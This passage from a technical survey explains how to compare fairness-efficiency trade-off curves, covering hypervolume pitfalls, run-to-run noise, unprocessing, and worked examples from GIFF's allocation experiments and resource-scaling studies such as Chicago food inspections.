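Two training runs with the same β can differ because the network starts from different random values or explores different actions. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) finds that this variation is large enough to distort comparisons between algorithms. In a sweep, differences caused by this randomness can look like effects of the weight.

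In JobAlloc, for example, nine weights between 0.1 and 0.8 all have the same exact solution, so any differences between the models trained with them are errors. If the errors in utility and variance were independent, an average of $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac19 \approx 2.8$ of the nine models would still be undominated, and a line joining them would look like a small trade-off curve.

Averaging several runs reduces the noise but can give a point that no single model achieves. For example, if half the runs at some β learn the monopoly in JobAlloc and the other half learn to give each agent 24, the average point has a utility of 98 and a variance of 937.5. A planner who deploys one of these models would get one of the two extremes, not the average. This problem may matter most for the fair-only design, whose results varied widely between runs at intermediate β.

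Kumar and Yeoh plot averages over five models on their trade-off curves and show bands of one standard deviation for utility and variance in separate charts. With five models, the standard error of an average is 45% of the standard deviation between models. The standard error of the difference between the averages at two weights is 63% of that standard deviation, if the models' results are independent and equally variable. Adding more weights to the sweep does not help distinguish neighbouring points, because their averages should differ less while the noise stays the same.

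Differences between whole methods can also be too small to distinguish from noise. In an advertising task with seven products, Siddique and colleagues compared six methods by hypervolume, which scores a set of trade-offs by the space it covers beyond a reference point. The averages over five runs ranged from 10.17 to 10.62 billion, with a reported spread of up to 2.45 billion. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is less than a fifth of that spread, so the ranking is weak evidence of which method is better.

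A smooth curve can still be inaccurate. When one split model produces the results for many values of β, they all share the errors of the same two estimators, so the whole curve can be in the wrong place. Only another training run would reveal this.

Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, notes that published frontiers often leave out the variation between runs. His tool draws attainment surfaces, which mark the trade-offs that a given share of the runs achieved or bettered. A planner could use them to see what nine runs in ten achieve, as well as what a typical run achieves.

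Selecting the undominated models adds a further bias, because some are undominated only by luck and may be dominated on new data. *Mind the Gap* (2022) shows that a user who picks the setting of one of these models may get a worse result than the frontier redrawn from test data suggests. It proposes drawing an optimistic and a pessimistic frontier from the test results of the selected settings. The equivalent for a learned allocation policy is to choose β on one set of episodes, then measure utility and inequality on new episodes, preferably with freshly trained models.

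## Comparing the curves of different methods

Researchers usually compare methods by sweeping each one over its own settings and plotting all the outcomes in one plane. The plot shows which combinations of total outcome and inequality each method can reach, which is what matters to a planner. Comparing two methods at the same weight does not show which offers the better trade-off, because β = 0.5 can produce a nearly equal allocation in one and a very unequal allocation in the other. Converting λ to β solves only part of this problem, since the fairness terms may also differ.

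Some methods have no common weight. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) compares five ways of training classifiers, programs that make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant a loan. Two of the methods take a cap on inequality. The others take a penalty weight, a factor that scales the fairness updates, or a preferred ratio between two losses.

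Most large comparisons of fairness methods concern classifiers. Accuracy replaces total outcome, and a difference between groups, such as in how often they receive a positive decision, replaces inequality. The ways of comparing curves are the same.

### Dominance and crossing curves

One curve dominates another if, for every point on the other curve, it has a point that is at least as good on both axes, and for at least one of those points, it has one that is strictly better. A planner should then prefer the method with the dominating curve, whatever the exchange rate between efficiency and equity. The dominance still holds under any change of scale that keeps the order of outcomes, such as replacing the variance with its square root.

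A comparison should count only the points each method has reached. At each level of inequality, a method should be credited with the highest total among its points with that much inequality or less, which gives a staircase-shaped curve. Joining two points with a straight line is justified only if the planner is willing to use a lottery or a rota to choose between them.

One method's curve can dominate another's for reasons other than the quality of the method. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) tries 10,000 pairs of group-specific cut-offs on income data, and the resulting frontier clearly dominates that of an earlier algorithm by Liu and Vicente. But Liu and Vicente trained their classifiers without access to group membership, which the cut-offs depend on. The gap between the frontiers therefore reflects the value of that information as well as the quality of the method.

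If two curves cross, neither method is better overall, so a comparison should report where they cross. On a set of face photographs, Sakata and Fukuchi found that FairBiNN reached smaller group differences than their own method, GFB. At the levels of group difference that both methods reached, GFB was often at least as accurate. A planner who needs the smallest differences should choose FairBiNN, while one who accepts moderate differences has reason to prefer GFB. A planner who can run both methods can also merge the curves and delete the dominated points.

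### The best fairness for a fixed loss

Another way to compare methods is to fix how much efficiency the planner will give up and look for the lowest inequality within that limit. Suppose the largest total is 100 and two methods reach these outcomes:

| Method | Outcomes (total, gap) | Lowest gap at a 5% loss | Lowest gap at a 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (100, 20), (97, 12), (90, 4) | 12 | 4 |
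| Q | (100, 20), (96, 9), (92, 7) | 9 | 7 |

Q is better at a limit of 5% and P is better at 10%, so comparing them at a single limit would hide the fact that their curves cross. The limit also has to be a percentage of the same largest total for both methods. If each loss is measured against a method's own best total, a method whose total never exceeds 80 can appear to achieve fairness with little loss.

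P's result at 5% may also be an artefact of its grid of weights. The sweep found no point between totals of 97 and 90, and a finer sweep might find one at 95 with a gap of 8. This can be fixed by adding weights near the limit, or by solving directly for the lowest inequality subject to a minimum total.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume reduces a whole curve to one number. The analyst chooses a reference point that is worse than the outcomes under comparison, draws a rectangle from it to each point on the curve, and measures the area of their union. In *Articulating User Preferences in Many-Objective Problems by Sampling the Weighted Hypervolume*, Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009) attribute the measure's popularity mainly to its agreement with dominance, meaning that if one set of points dominates another, the dominating set has a strictly larger hypervolume.

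The converse is false, because a larger hypervolume does not imply dominance. Suppose higher is better on both axes. Method 1 reaches (8, 8), and method 2 reaches (10, 3) and (3, 10), so neither dominates the other. With the reference point at (0, 0), method 1 covers $8 \times 8 = 64$. Method 2 covers two rectangles of 30 that overlap in a square of 9, so its area is 51. Moving the reference point changes the ranking:

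| Reference point | Area of method 1 | Area of method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 64 | 51 |
| (−3.25, −3.25) | 126.6 | 126.6 |
| (−10, −10) | 324 | 351 |

Method 1's advantage is the square between 3 and 8 on both axes, which has an area of 25 wherever the reference point is. Method 2's advantage is two strips, each 2 units wide, that extend back to the reference point. At $(-r, -r)$ each strip is $3 + r$ long, so method 2 leads once $4(3+r) > 25$, or $r > 3.25$. Moving the reference point farther away therefore favors extreme outcomes over balanced ones.

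*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common rule that places the reference point slightly beyond the worst values among the undominated outcomes of all the methods together. One version places it a tenth of the range beyond them. In the example, this gives (2.3, 2.3), and method 1 wins by 32.5 to 10.3. Adding a third method with outcomes of (11, −10) and (−10, 11) moves the reference point to (−12.1, −12.1), and method 2 then beats method 1 by 439 to 404, although neither of these two methods has changed.

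Sakata and Fukuchi checked their rankings by moving the reference point between 1/80 and 1/2 of the range beyond the worst values. The rankings stayed the same on two datasets and changed a little on the other two. This check is useful but can miss a reversal, as it would in the example with two methods, where the ranking changes only at 0.89 of the range, beyond the distances they tested.

Rescaling an axis linearly is harmless if the reference point moves with it, because every area grows or shrinks by the same factor. Replacing the variance with its square root, the standard deviation, is not linear and can reverse the ranking. Let the reference point have a total of 0 and a variance of 100:

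| Method | Total | Variance | Area with variance | Standard deviation | Area with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 25 | 14 × 75 = 1,050 | 5 | 14 × 5 = 70 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 × 96 = 960 | 2 | 10 × 8 = 80 |

Hypervolume can also depend almost entirely on one axis. Watanabe considers two objectives to minimize, one ranging from 0 to 0.00001 and the other from 0 to 1, with a reference point of (1.1, 1.1). Finding a solution in the best 1% on the first objective leaves the hypervolume practically unchanged, while doing so on the second can make it 10.9 times as large. A fairness measure that varies only between 0.01 and 0.03 likewise has little effect on the hypervolume if its reference value is 1. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), for example, uses a reference point of (1, 1) for all its comparisons.

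The choice of reference point thus reflects a preference. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) deliberately uses one that favours fairness, because fairness was harder to improve than accuracy in its experiments. Auger and colleagues make the preference explicit by giving some regions of the plane more weight than others when adding up the area. A planner can get much of the same benefit by placing the reference point at the lowest acceptable total and the highest acceptable inequality, so that outcomes beyond either limit add nothing to the score.

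### Bad settings and bad frontiers

A sweep may return dominated points, especially when the method involves training. Ordinary hypervolume ignores them. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore add an "inverted" hypervolume, which covers the area between the dominated points and a reference point at the best corner of the plane, so a lower value is better. The two scores disagree about FairBiNN and GFB:

| Dataset | Hypervolume, FairBiNN | Hypervolume, GFB | Inverted, FairBiNN | Inverted, GFB |
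|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.692 | 0.820 | 0.383 | 0.227 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 0.888 | 0.858 | 0.258 | 0.101 |
| Adult (income) | 0.755 | 0.801 | 0.351 | 0.251 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.841 | 0.816 | 0.216 | 0.140 |

Sakata and Fukuchi conclude that GFB has the more stable trade-off curve, which matters to an operator who will change the setting without testing it first. An operator who can test the settings beforehand will discard the dominated ones, so ordinary hypervolume is the more relevant score for them. FairBiNN has the higher hypervolume on two of the four datasets.

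GFB also had an advantage in tuning. Sakata and Fukuchi chose the GFB and FairBayes models with the largest hypervolume on validation data, but the EPO and YOTO models with the smallest validation loss. The final comparison used hypervolume, which EPO and YOTO had not been tuned for.

### Methods that offer one point

Some methods have no fairness setting and produce a single outcome. A point on another method's curve may dominate this outcome, or the outcome may dominate part of the curve. If neither happens, the outcome adds one more option. To get a curve from such methods, researchers often vary other training settings and hope that fairness varies too. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) finds that this can leave part of the fairness range without any solutions.

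Researchers also reduce full curves to a single point for simplicity, as in the comparison of DECAF with FEN and SOTO. The result then depends partly on the rule for choosing that point. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, use a rule that guards against levelling down. They first tune a model with no fairness term. For each fairness method, they then look for versions that are more accurate than this model for both groups and choose the one with the smallest accuracy gap. They consider versions that help the worse-off group at the expense of the other only if there are none that improve both.

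On seven image datasets, most fairness methods did not clearly beat the well-tuned ordinary model under this rule. Data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, often improved both accuracy and fairness. The rule suits a planner who refuses to harm either group. It is less informative for a planner who would accept a small loss to the better-off group, because it ignores versions of the model that cause such a loss whenever a harmless version exists.

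Another approach is to sort single results into categories, as *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024) does with a tool called Fairea. The paper's method, FairHOME, achieved a "win-win" or "good" trade-off in 87.7% of cases. It had a "lose-lose" result in 3.8% of cases, compared with 6.4% to 29.2% for existing methods. These percentages measure how often a method helps, but not by how much.

### Unprocessing

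In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed postprocessing, which equalises a classifier's error rates across groups by giving each group its own cut-off on the model's score, without changing the trained model. Hundreds of later papers reported improvements on it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two errors confounded many of these comparisons. Researchers usually ran postprocessing at exactly equal error rates while allowing other methods some difference between groups. The methods also started from different underlying models, so a better result could come from a better model rather than a better fairness method.

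Their remedy works even when a rival offers only one point:

1. Take the rival's fairness-trained model and choose the group cut-offs that maximise its accuracy, with no limit on unfairness. This is unprocessing.
2. Compare the result with other models at the same stage, where none has a fairness limit.
3. Apply postprocessing to the models at a series of fairness limits, which gives each of them a full curve.

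The procedure requires access to the rival's scores, since its final decisions alone leave no cut-off to move.

Cruz and Hardt combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods and trained 11,000 models, 1,000 for each of 11 scenarios. In each scenario they unprocessed every model, chose the most accurate one on validation data without regard to fairness, and postprocessed it at fairness limits 0.01 apart. On separate test data, the curve from this model matched or beat all the other models, within 95% confidence intervals.

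Fairness methods still produced the most accurate model after unprocessing on three of the five main census tasks. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to the methods' better risk scores, which postprocessing could then use.

The result covers only equal error rates on tabular data, where standard models are probably close to the best possible predictor. Theory suggests that postprocessing works well in that situation, but there are known counterexamples in other situations. Group-specific cut-offs also require the decision-maker to use group membership, which the law sometimes forbids.

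Later work has partly taken this result into account. In *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, the only postprocessing method is Cruz and Hardt's version. Sakata and Fukuchi tested images, which Cruz and Hardt had left out, and used a different fairness criterion, equal rates of positive decisions. Their method, GFB, retrains a model's internal features so that postprocessing loses less accuracy. Compared with plain postprocessing, it raised hypervolume from 0.726 to 0.820 on CelebA but only from 0.785 to 0.801 on the Adult income table. This fits the view that plain postprocessing is hardest to improve on for tabular data, although the gain on the COMPAS table, from 0.760 to 0.816, was larger than on Adult and varied widely between runs.

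### Unequal grids

Adding points to a sweep can never reduce its hypervolume or worsen its best fairness at a fixed loss, so the method with the denser grid has an advantage. Counting points is even more sensitive to the grid. *FairRF* (2026) compares methods by how many undominated solutions each supplies, so twenty nearly identical solutions would beat five that cover the whole frontier. Which method leads in that comparison also depends on the fairness measure.

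Giving each method the same number of settings, as Sakata and Fukuchi did with ten, is a partial remedy because some methods take much longer to produce each point. On CelebA, EPO took about 4,580 seconds of training per setting, or nearly 13 hours for ten, while GFB took 2,980 seconds for all ten together. In the time EPO took for ten settings, an analyst could have trained GFB fifteen times and kept the best model. Equal numbers of points are appropriate for judging the curves themselves, but an analyst deciding which method to use with a fixed amount of computing time would need to compare them at equal computing time.

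If the problem is small enough to solve exactly, bisection removes the difficulty of comparing curves with different numbers of points, because it continues until no weight can add another corner to the curve. With trained models, extra points improve coverage but also add noise, so the method with more runs is more likely to produce a good result by chance.

### Held-out data and uncertainty

Analysts should remove that luck by choosing the settings on one set of data and measuring both outcomes on another. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* computes hypervolume on test data, but also uses the test results to decide which models are on the frontier. Its scores are probably too high as a result, especially for methods that produce many models.

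The choice of data can even change whether a method seems to work. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one postprocessing tool in eight evaluations, in areas including lending, criminal justice and education. Where groups' rates of positive decisions initially differed by more than 0.2, the tool reduced the gap in nine of fourteen cases. Each of the five failures disappeared with one of two changes, either fitting the cut-offs on held-out data or excluding very small groups. Small groups matter because the gap depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest rates, and a small group's rate can be extreme by chance.

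Total outcome and inequality are both estimates, so each point on the curve needs a margin of error on both axes. The same people determine both numbers, so the errors may be correlated, which separate error bars don't show. It is better to resample the test cases many times, recompute both estimates for both methods on each resample, and count how often one method is ahead. Cruz and Hardt's confidence intervals come from this kind of resampling, so they account for random variation in which cases are in the test data but not for random variation from training.

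When each method is run several times, Watanabe's attainment surfaces show the uncertainty in both the total and the gap. For example, if four of five runs of method P reach a total of at least 95 with a gap of at most 5, but only two of five runs of method Q do, then P reaches this trade-off more reliably, whatever the average curves look like.

Comparing methods run by run can also be clearer than comparing averages. On UTKFace, the middle half of the differences in hypervolume between matched runs lay between 0.013 and 0.043 in FairBiNN's favour over GFB. The averages make this advantage look weak, because they differ by 0.03 and each method has a standard deviation of about 0.025. On COMPAS the average difference was similar, but the middle half of the matched differences included zero.

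### GIFF: fairness from existing value estimates

Kumar and Yeoh's GIFF (October 2025) is a useful test of these rules because its evidence includes whole curves, fixed losses and a grid of settings. GIFF needs no fairness training. It starts from the value $Q_i(a)$ that agent $i$ already assigns to action $a$, and from the utilities $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that the agents have accumulated.

GIFF first calculates how much a fairness function $F$ would change if agent $i$ alone received that value:

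$$\Delta F_i(a) = F(z_1, \dots, z_i + Q_i(a), \dots, z_n) - F(z_1, \dots, z_n).$$

It then corrects for the needs of others. Let $\overline{\Delta F}_{-i}(a)$ be the average fairness gain if another agent who could take the action received it instead. The correction is

$$C_i(a) = \big[\Delta F_i(a) - \overline{\Delta F}_{-i}(a)\big]\,\big[Q_i(a) - \min_{a'} Q_i(a')\big].$$

The first bracket is negative if others would improve fairness more. The second measures how much the action matters to agent $i$. The central allocator then maximises the sum of the adjusted values

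$$(1-\beta)\,Q_i(a) + \beta\,\big[\Delta F_i(a) + \delta\, C_i(a)\big],$$

where δ controls the strength of the correction.

Suppose three agents have utilities of 6, 3 and 0, and one of them can receive a resource worth 3 to any of them. The alternative is to receive nothing. With the negative variance as $F$, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the values are:

| Utility so far | Fairness gain | Average gain if another agent gets it | Correction $C$ | Adjusted value |
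|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −8 | 1 | −27 | −3.85 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 4 | −5 | 27 | 4.85 |

All three agents tie at 3 without a fairness term, and adding one gives the resource to the agent with nothing. This would happen even at δ = 0, but the correction widens the difference. The size of the correction depends on the units of utility. If variance is the fairness measure, the fairness gain is in squared units and the correction is in cubed units, so changing from hours to minutes would require new values of both β and δ.

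### Why the surrogate is a lower bound

Each fairness gain is calculated for one agent alone, but the allocator serves many at once. Kumar and Yeoh call the sum of these gains a surrogate for the true joint gain. They prove that the sum never exceeds the joint gain for α-fairness, the negative variance, generalised Gini functions and the minimum utility. The proof assumes that no agent's utility falls and that the values $Q$ equal the agents' actual gains in that step.

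For α-fairness the two are equal, because the function is a sum of separate terms for each agent. For the variance, write

$$-\text{Var}(z) = \bar z^{\,2} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i^2.$$

The second part is a sum over agents, so its change is the same whether we add the gains together or one at a time. The squared mean also contains products of different agents' gains, which the separate calculations miss. If the gains are $y_1, \dots, y_n$, then

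$$\text{joint gain} - \text{surrogate} = \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i<j} y_i\, y_j \;\ge\; 0.$$

A lower bound can still lead to a poor decision. Suppose two agents have nothing and each could receive 1. Serving both keeps them equal, so the joint fairness gain is 0. But giving 1 to either agent alone raises the variance by 0.25, so the surrogate, which adds the two effects, is −0.5. The correction is zero because the agents are identical. GIFF therefore scores serving both at $2(1-\beta) - 0.5\beta$, which is negative when β exceeds 0.8. Above that weight it serves neither agent, which levels both down without making them more equal.

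The theorem also does not cover the Gini coefficient, for which the bound can fail. Suppose two agents have utilities of 1 and 3, and each gains 2. The coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.125, a joint fairness gain of 0.125. The separate gains are 0.25 for the poorer agent and −0.083 for the richer one. They add up to 0.167, so the surrogate overstates the gain in fairness.

Kumar and Yeoh also prove that raising β never lowers the surrogate within a single decision. The proof covers GIFF without its correction and does not guarantee that the fairness measure itself improves.

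### The ride-matching test

The first experiment simulated 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan, using real requests from between 8 am and noon. Kumar and Yeoh compared GIFF with Simple Incentives (SI), an earlier method they had developed with a colleague. They also tested SI(+), a variant that keeps bonuses for fairer matches but removes penalties for less fair ones. All methods used the same value estimates, so differences in the underlying model cannot explain the results. They measured efficiency as the share of requests served.

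For passengers, the aim was to reduce the variance in service rates between pairs of neighbourhoods. GIFF had a better curve than SI, but SI(+), an improved version of SI, did slightly better than plain GIFF. A GIFF variant with the same change matched SI(+).

For drivers, the aim was to reduce the variance in the number of trips. GIFF kept reducing it as β rose. SI(+) reduced it at first but then increased it, and at high weights left drivers less equal than with no fairness term. An operator who assumes that a higher weight always means more fairness could therefore make drivers less equal by raising it. The reversal is weaker evidence about which method can reach better outcomes, because an operator who had seen the whole curve would never choose those weights. That comparison depends on the rest of the curve, where Kumar and Yeoh also report a better trade-off for GIFF.

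The test covers one city and one part of the day, and Kumar and Yeoh report no repeated runs or confidence intervals for it. The collapse of SI(+) is still large enough to be a convincing warning, but small gaps between the curves are not strong evidence that the methods differ.

### The homelessness test

The second experiment assigned 13,940 households to four interventions: emergency shelter, transitional housing, rapid rehousing and prevention services. A statistical model had estimated each household's probability of becoming homeless again under each one. The simulation handled households in 30-day windows, with the number of places for each intervention fixed at its historical total.

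Kumar and Yeoh repeated the experiment for 38 groupings, such as race, gender and family size. In each, the aim was to lower the Gini coefficient of the groups' average re-entry probabilities. They used two scores:

- The price of fairness is total expected re-entry divided by its value without a fairness term. A price of 1.05 means 5% more re-entries.
- The benefit of fairness is the percentage fall in the Gini coefficient.

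For each limit on the price, Kumar and Yeoh plotted the distribution, over the 38 groupings, of the benefit each method achieved. This repeats the comparison of best fairness at a fixed loss over many definitions of the groups. The competing method was SI-X, which they adapted from SI for this test.

GIFF had a higher average benefit than SI-X and reduced the Gini coefficient by 60% on nine groupings in ten. It also did better on the difficult groupings. Kumar and Yeoh measured how far each method fell behind on the groupings where it was not the best. GIFF's shortfall was usually close to zero, while SI-X's exceeded 40 percentage points in the worst tenth of its cases. Reporting both the average and the bad cases is a strength of the design, because a good average can hide a complete failure for some groupings.

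The size of the advantage is uncertain for two reasons. First, the 38 groupings all use the same households and estimated probabilities, so they are not independent experiments. The spread of results across them shows how sensitive the methods are to the choice of groups, but not how much the results would vary with new households. Second, the test uses the same estimated probabilities to choose allocations and to score them, so it cannot detect errors in the estimates.

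SI-X may be a weak method to compare GIFF against. Its fairness bonus multiplies two differences between probabilities, and the product is often a few hundredths or less, so SI-X may need much larger weights than GIFF to cover the same range. The bonus is also positive when a household from a better-off group gets an intervention that is worse than its group's average, even though Kumar and Yeoh describe this case as discouraged.

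The benefit score measures relative change, so a fall in the Gini coefficient from 0.02 to 0.008 and one from 0.2 to 0.08 both count as 60%, though the second is ten times as large. The score also doesn't distinguish better results for the worse-off groups from worse results for the better-off ones. The limit on efficiency loss restricts the total harm, but each group's re-entry rate before and after would show who gained.

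GIFF's theory does not fill these gaps. Its lower bound does not hold for the Gini coefficient, and its assumption about gains fails because a group's average re-entry probability can fall as well as rise. The homelessness results therefore depend on the experiment alone.

### The job-allocation test

The third experiment returned to JobAlloc, the job-sharing problem in which every handover wastes a step. Kumar and Yeoh's target was the plan that gives each of the four agents 24, for a total of 96. Constant turn-taking earns a total of only 50.

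This problem shows why GIFF needs its correction. Under α-fairness or a generalised Gini function with positive weights, any gain to anyone counts as an improvement. Keeping the job always gives its holder a positive fairness gain, while leaving gives none, so without the correction the agent would stay forever, even at β = 1. The correction lowers the value of staying once other agents would benefit more.

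With α-fairness, GIFF came close to the target at a δ of about 0.1. With the generalised Gini function, the correction began to have an effect at about 0.3, and high values of both β and δ led to constant turn-taking. A planner therefore has to search over two settings, but each trial requires only a simulation and no training.

Kumar and Yeoh emphasise that GIFF finds this plan without information about the length of the episode. The rule that adjusts the values at each step does not use the length, but the search scores each pair of β and δ on complete episodes of 100 steps, so the chosen pair can depend on it. Testing that pair on episodes of 50 or 200 steps would show whether it works at other lengths.

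## How the choice of measure and the amount of resource change the curve

A trade-off curve holds for one supply of the resource and one way of measuring total outcome and inequality. If the supply grows, the curve moves. Whether the conflict between efficiency and equity then looks larger, smaller or unchanged depends on the measures.

Singh and colleagues illustrate this with street sweeping. At first, streets in region A wait 2 days between cleanings and streets in region B wait 1 day. A large grant pays for more sweepers and cuts the waits to 6 hours in A and 3 hours in B. The benefit in the table is the number of "clean days" in a 30-day month, which is 30 minus the wait in days.

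| | Before the grant | After the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Waits (A, B) | 48 hours, 24 hours | 6 hours, 3 hours |
| Gap between waits | 24 hours | 3 hours |
| Ratio of waits | 2 | 2 |
| Clean days (A, B) | 28, 29 | 29.75, 29.875 |
| Ratio of clean days | 0.966 | 0.996 |

The gap has fallen by seven-eighths, but the ratio of waits has not changed. The ratio of clean days was close to 1 even before the grant, but it depends on the length of the period. Over a week, the regions start with 5 and 6 clean days, and the ratio is only 0.83.

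Singh and colleagues think it is unreasonable to conclude that fairness has not improved just because the ratio of waits is constant. They suggest that readers who still find waits of 6 hours and 3 hours unfair imagine waits of 6 seconds and 3 seconds instead.

### Homogeneous functions

A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying all its inputs by $s$ multiplies its value by $s^k$:

$$f(sx) = s^k f(x).$$

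In the example with ten divisible units, group A gets 2 points per unit and group B gets 1. Doubling a group's units doubles its utility, so both utilities have degree 1. A wait that halves when the number of sweepers doubles has degree −1. The ratio of two functions with the same degree has degree 0, so the ratio of waits stays at 2.

A measure's degree in the resource is its degree in the utilities times the utilities' degree in the resource. Multiplying every utility by a constant, as a change of units does, multiplies the total and the gap by that constant and the variance by its square. So if waits have degree −1 in the resource, the gap between them also has degree −1, and their variance has degree −2.

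Singh and colleagues prove that if the resource is divisible and both the utilities and the objective are homogeneous, the best allocation keeps its proportions as the supply grows. Every way of dividing the larger supply is a scaled-up version of a way of dividing the smaller one. Scaling multiplies the score of every division by the same positive number, so their ranking doesn't change.

"Total minus λ times the gap" is homogeneous, but "total minus λ times the variance" is not, because doubling every utility doubles the total but quadruples the variance. With the variance penalty at λ = 0.1, A receives 5.56 of ten units (56%) but only 8.89 of twenty (44%). To keep A's share at 56% when the resource doubles, the planner would have to halve λ, as they would if a change of units doubled every utility.

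### Needs met or outcomes produced

Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing a resource. One, need-based utility, counts the resource a group receives, adjusted for how much the group needs it or can use it. Their example uses the simplest version, which is linear, with the same yields as groups A and B. Making the groups' utilities equal lowers the total from 20 to 13.33 with ten units, and from 40 to 26.67 with twenty. Doubling the supply doubles the loss, and it also doubles the gap between the groups in the allocation with the largest total, from 20 to 40, but the share of the total lost is still one third. Singh and colleagues therefore warn that the price of fairness, as a ratio, can hide the effect of a larger supply.

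An outcome-based utility counts what the resource achieves. Suppose each group has a fixed amount of work to finish, and more units finish it sooner. If A gets $x$ of $n$ units, its wait is $1/(2x)$ and B's is $1/(n-x)$. Each group's benefit is 1 minus its wait. The total wait is smallest when moving a little of the resource from one group to the other no longer helps:

$$\frac{1}{2x^2} = \frac{1}{(n-x)^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n - x = \sqrt{2}\,x.$$

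B gets 1.41 times as many units as A but still waits longer.

| Allocation with the smallest total wait | 2 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Waits (A, B) | 0.60, 0.85 | 0.12, 0.17 |
| Gap | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Shorter wait ÷ longer wait | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Benefits (A, B) | 0.40, 0.15 | 0.88, 0.83 |
| Smaller benefit ÷ larger benefit | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Extra total wait if the groups are made equal | 0.043 | 0.009 |

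In this version, a larger supply brings the two ends of the frontier closer together, whereas in the need-based version it pushes them apart. Which version fits often depends on what people value. Singh and colleagues give the example of police officers, whom residents may value for the feeling of safety their presence creates or for the crime they prevent.

They attribute the shrinking frontier to diminishing returns, but these alone are not enough to shrink it. Suppose the utilities are $2\sqrt{x}$ and $\sqrt{n-x}$, so each additional unit helps less than the one before. The largest total gives A four-fifths of the units, and the gap grows from 4.24 with ten units to 8.49 with forty. The frontier shrinks in the outcome-based example because both groups approach a ceiling on benefits.

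### How fast the ends of the frontier move

Singh and colleagues generalise these examples by comparing two allocations, the one with the best total and the fairest one, as the supply grows by a factor of $s$. The efficiency gap is the difference in their average utility or average cost, and the fairness gap is the difference in their fairness scores.

Their absolute score is a constant minus the square root of the summed squared deviations from the average. Their relative score takes each group's utility and the average, divides the smaller by the larger, and then takes the geometric mean of these ratios over groups. With two groups, this is the square root of the smaller utility divided by the larger.

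| | Needs, as a benefit | Needs, as a cost | Outcomes, as a benefit | Outcomes, as a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gap | grows as $s^k$ | grows as $s^k$ | shrinks as $s^{-k}$ | shrinks as $s^{-k}$ |
| Absolute fairness gap | grows as $s^k$ | grows as $s^k$ | shrinks as $s^{-k}$ | shrinks as $s^{-k}$ |
| Relative fairness gap | constant | grows at least as fast as $s^k$ | shrinks at least as fast as $s^{-k}$ | constant |

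The absolute entry for outcomes as a benefit follows in two steps. Let group $i$'s benefit be $C - c_i$, where the cost $c_i$ has degree $-k$. With $s$ times the resource, each benefit becomes $C - s^{-k}c_i$ and the average becomes $C - s^{-k}\bar c$. The constant cancels when we subtract:

$$\big(C - s^{-k}c_i\big) - \big(C - s^{-k}\bar c\big) = -s^{-k}\,(c_i - \bar c).$$

Every deviation shrinks by a factor of $s^k$ at both ends of the frontier, so the gap between the two scores does too. In the waiting-time example, $s = 5$ and $k = 1$, so the gap falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

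The constant $C$ does not cancel in a ratio. As $s$ grows, $(C - s^{-k}c_i)/(C - s^{-k}\bar c)$ approaches $C/C = 1$, so the groups look almost equal once the costs are small relative to $C$. The ratio of the costs themselves does not depend on $s$, because the factor $s^{-k}$ cancels.

The two "at least" entries need further assumptions, including that the fairest allocation is perfectly equal. For needs expressed as a cost, the growth is also limited because the relative score lies between 0 and 1, and the result holds only while every cost stays positive.

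### Food inspections in Chicago

To test whether these patterns hold in messier conditions, Singh and colleagues simulated food inspections using data on more than 18,000 inspections in Chicago between September 2011 and October 2014. The city's health department had developed a model to predict which establishments had critical violations, the kind most likely to cause illness. In a simulation over a two-month test period, inspecting the riskiest places first found these violations 7 days sooner on average than the usual order.

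But the model also used how strict each inspector was. Strict inspectors were more common in some parts of the city, so the schedule reached violations there earlier than in other regions. Singh and colleagues took the department's schedule as the efficient allocation. For the fair one, they adapted a "sanitarian-blind" method from their earlier work (the department calls its inspectors sanitarians).

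The comparison of the two schedules covered nine regions, with between 2 and 35 inspectors and 16 two-month test windows. A region's cost was the average number of days before an inspector reached its establishments with critical violations. Its benefit was that cost subtracted from about 1,200 days, the time two inspectors need for the whole schedule.

The results matched the outcome-based half of the table. As the number of inspectors rose, the schedules differed less in efficiency and absolute fairness, whether the analysts used benefits or costs. The relative gap in benefits also shrank, but by that measure the efficient schedule looked fairly equal even with few inspectors. The 1,200-day baseline helps explain this, since it turns delays of 20 and 40 days into benefits of 1,180 and 1,160 days, a ratio of 0.98. The relative gap in costs hardly changed with the number of inspectors, as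 the theory predicts.

Unlike in the simple examples, the fair schedule never made the regions fully equal, because the locations of violations are not known in advance. Drawing the number of daily inspections from a gamma or Poisson distribution, instead of keeping it uniform, did not significantly change the patterns.

Much of the agreement follows from the study's design, so it is less impressive than it looks. Changing the number of inspectors only changes how quickly they work through the same ordered list, so halving the number roughly doubles every delay. The two schedules also use rules from earlier work, and neither was found by directly optimising the total or the equality of the regions. The study shows that the predicted pattern is still visible despite rounding, noise and nine unequal regions, but it does not show that real inspection delays would fall in this way if the city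 hired more staff.

### Absolute or relative disparity

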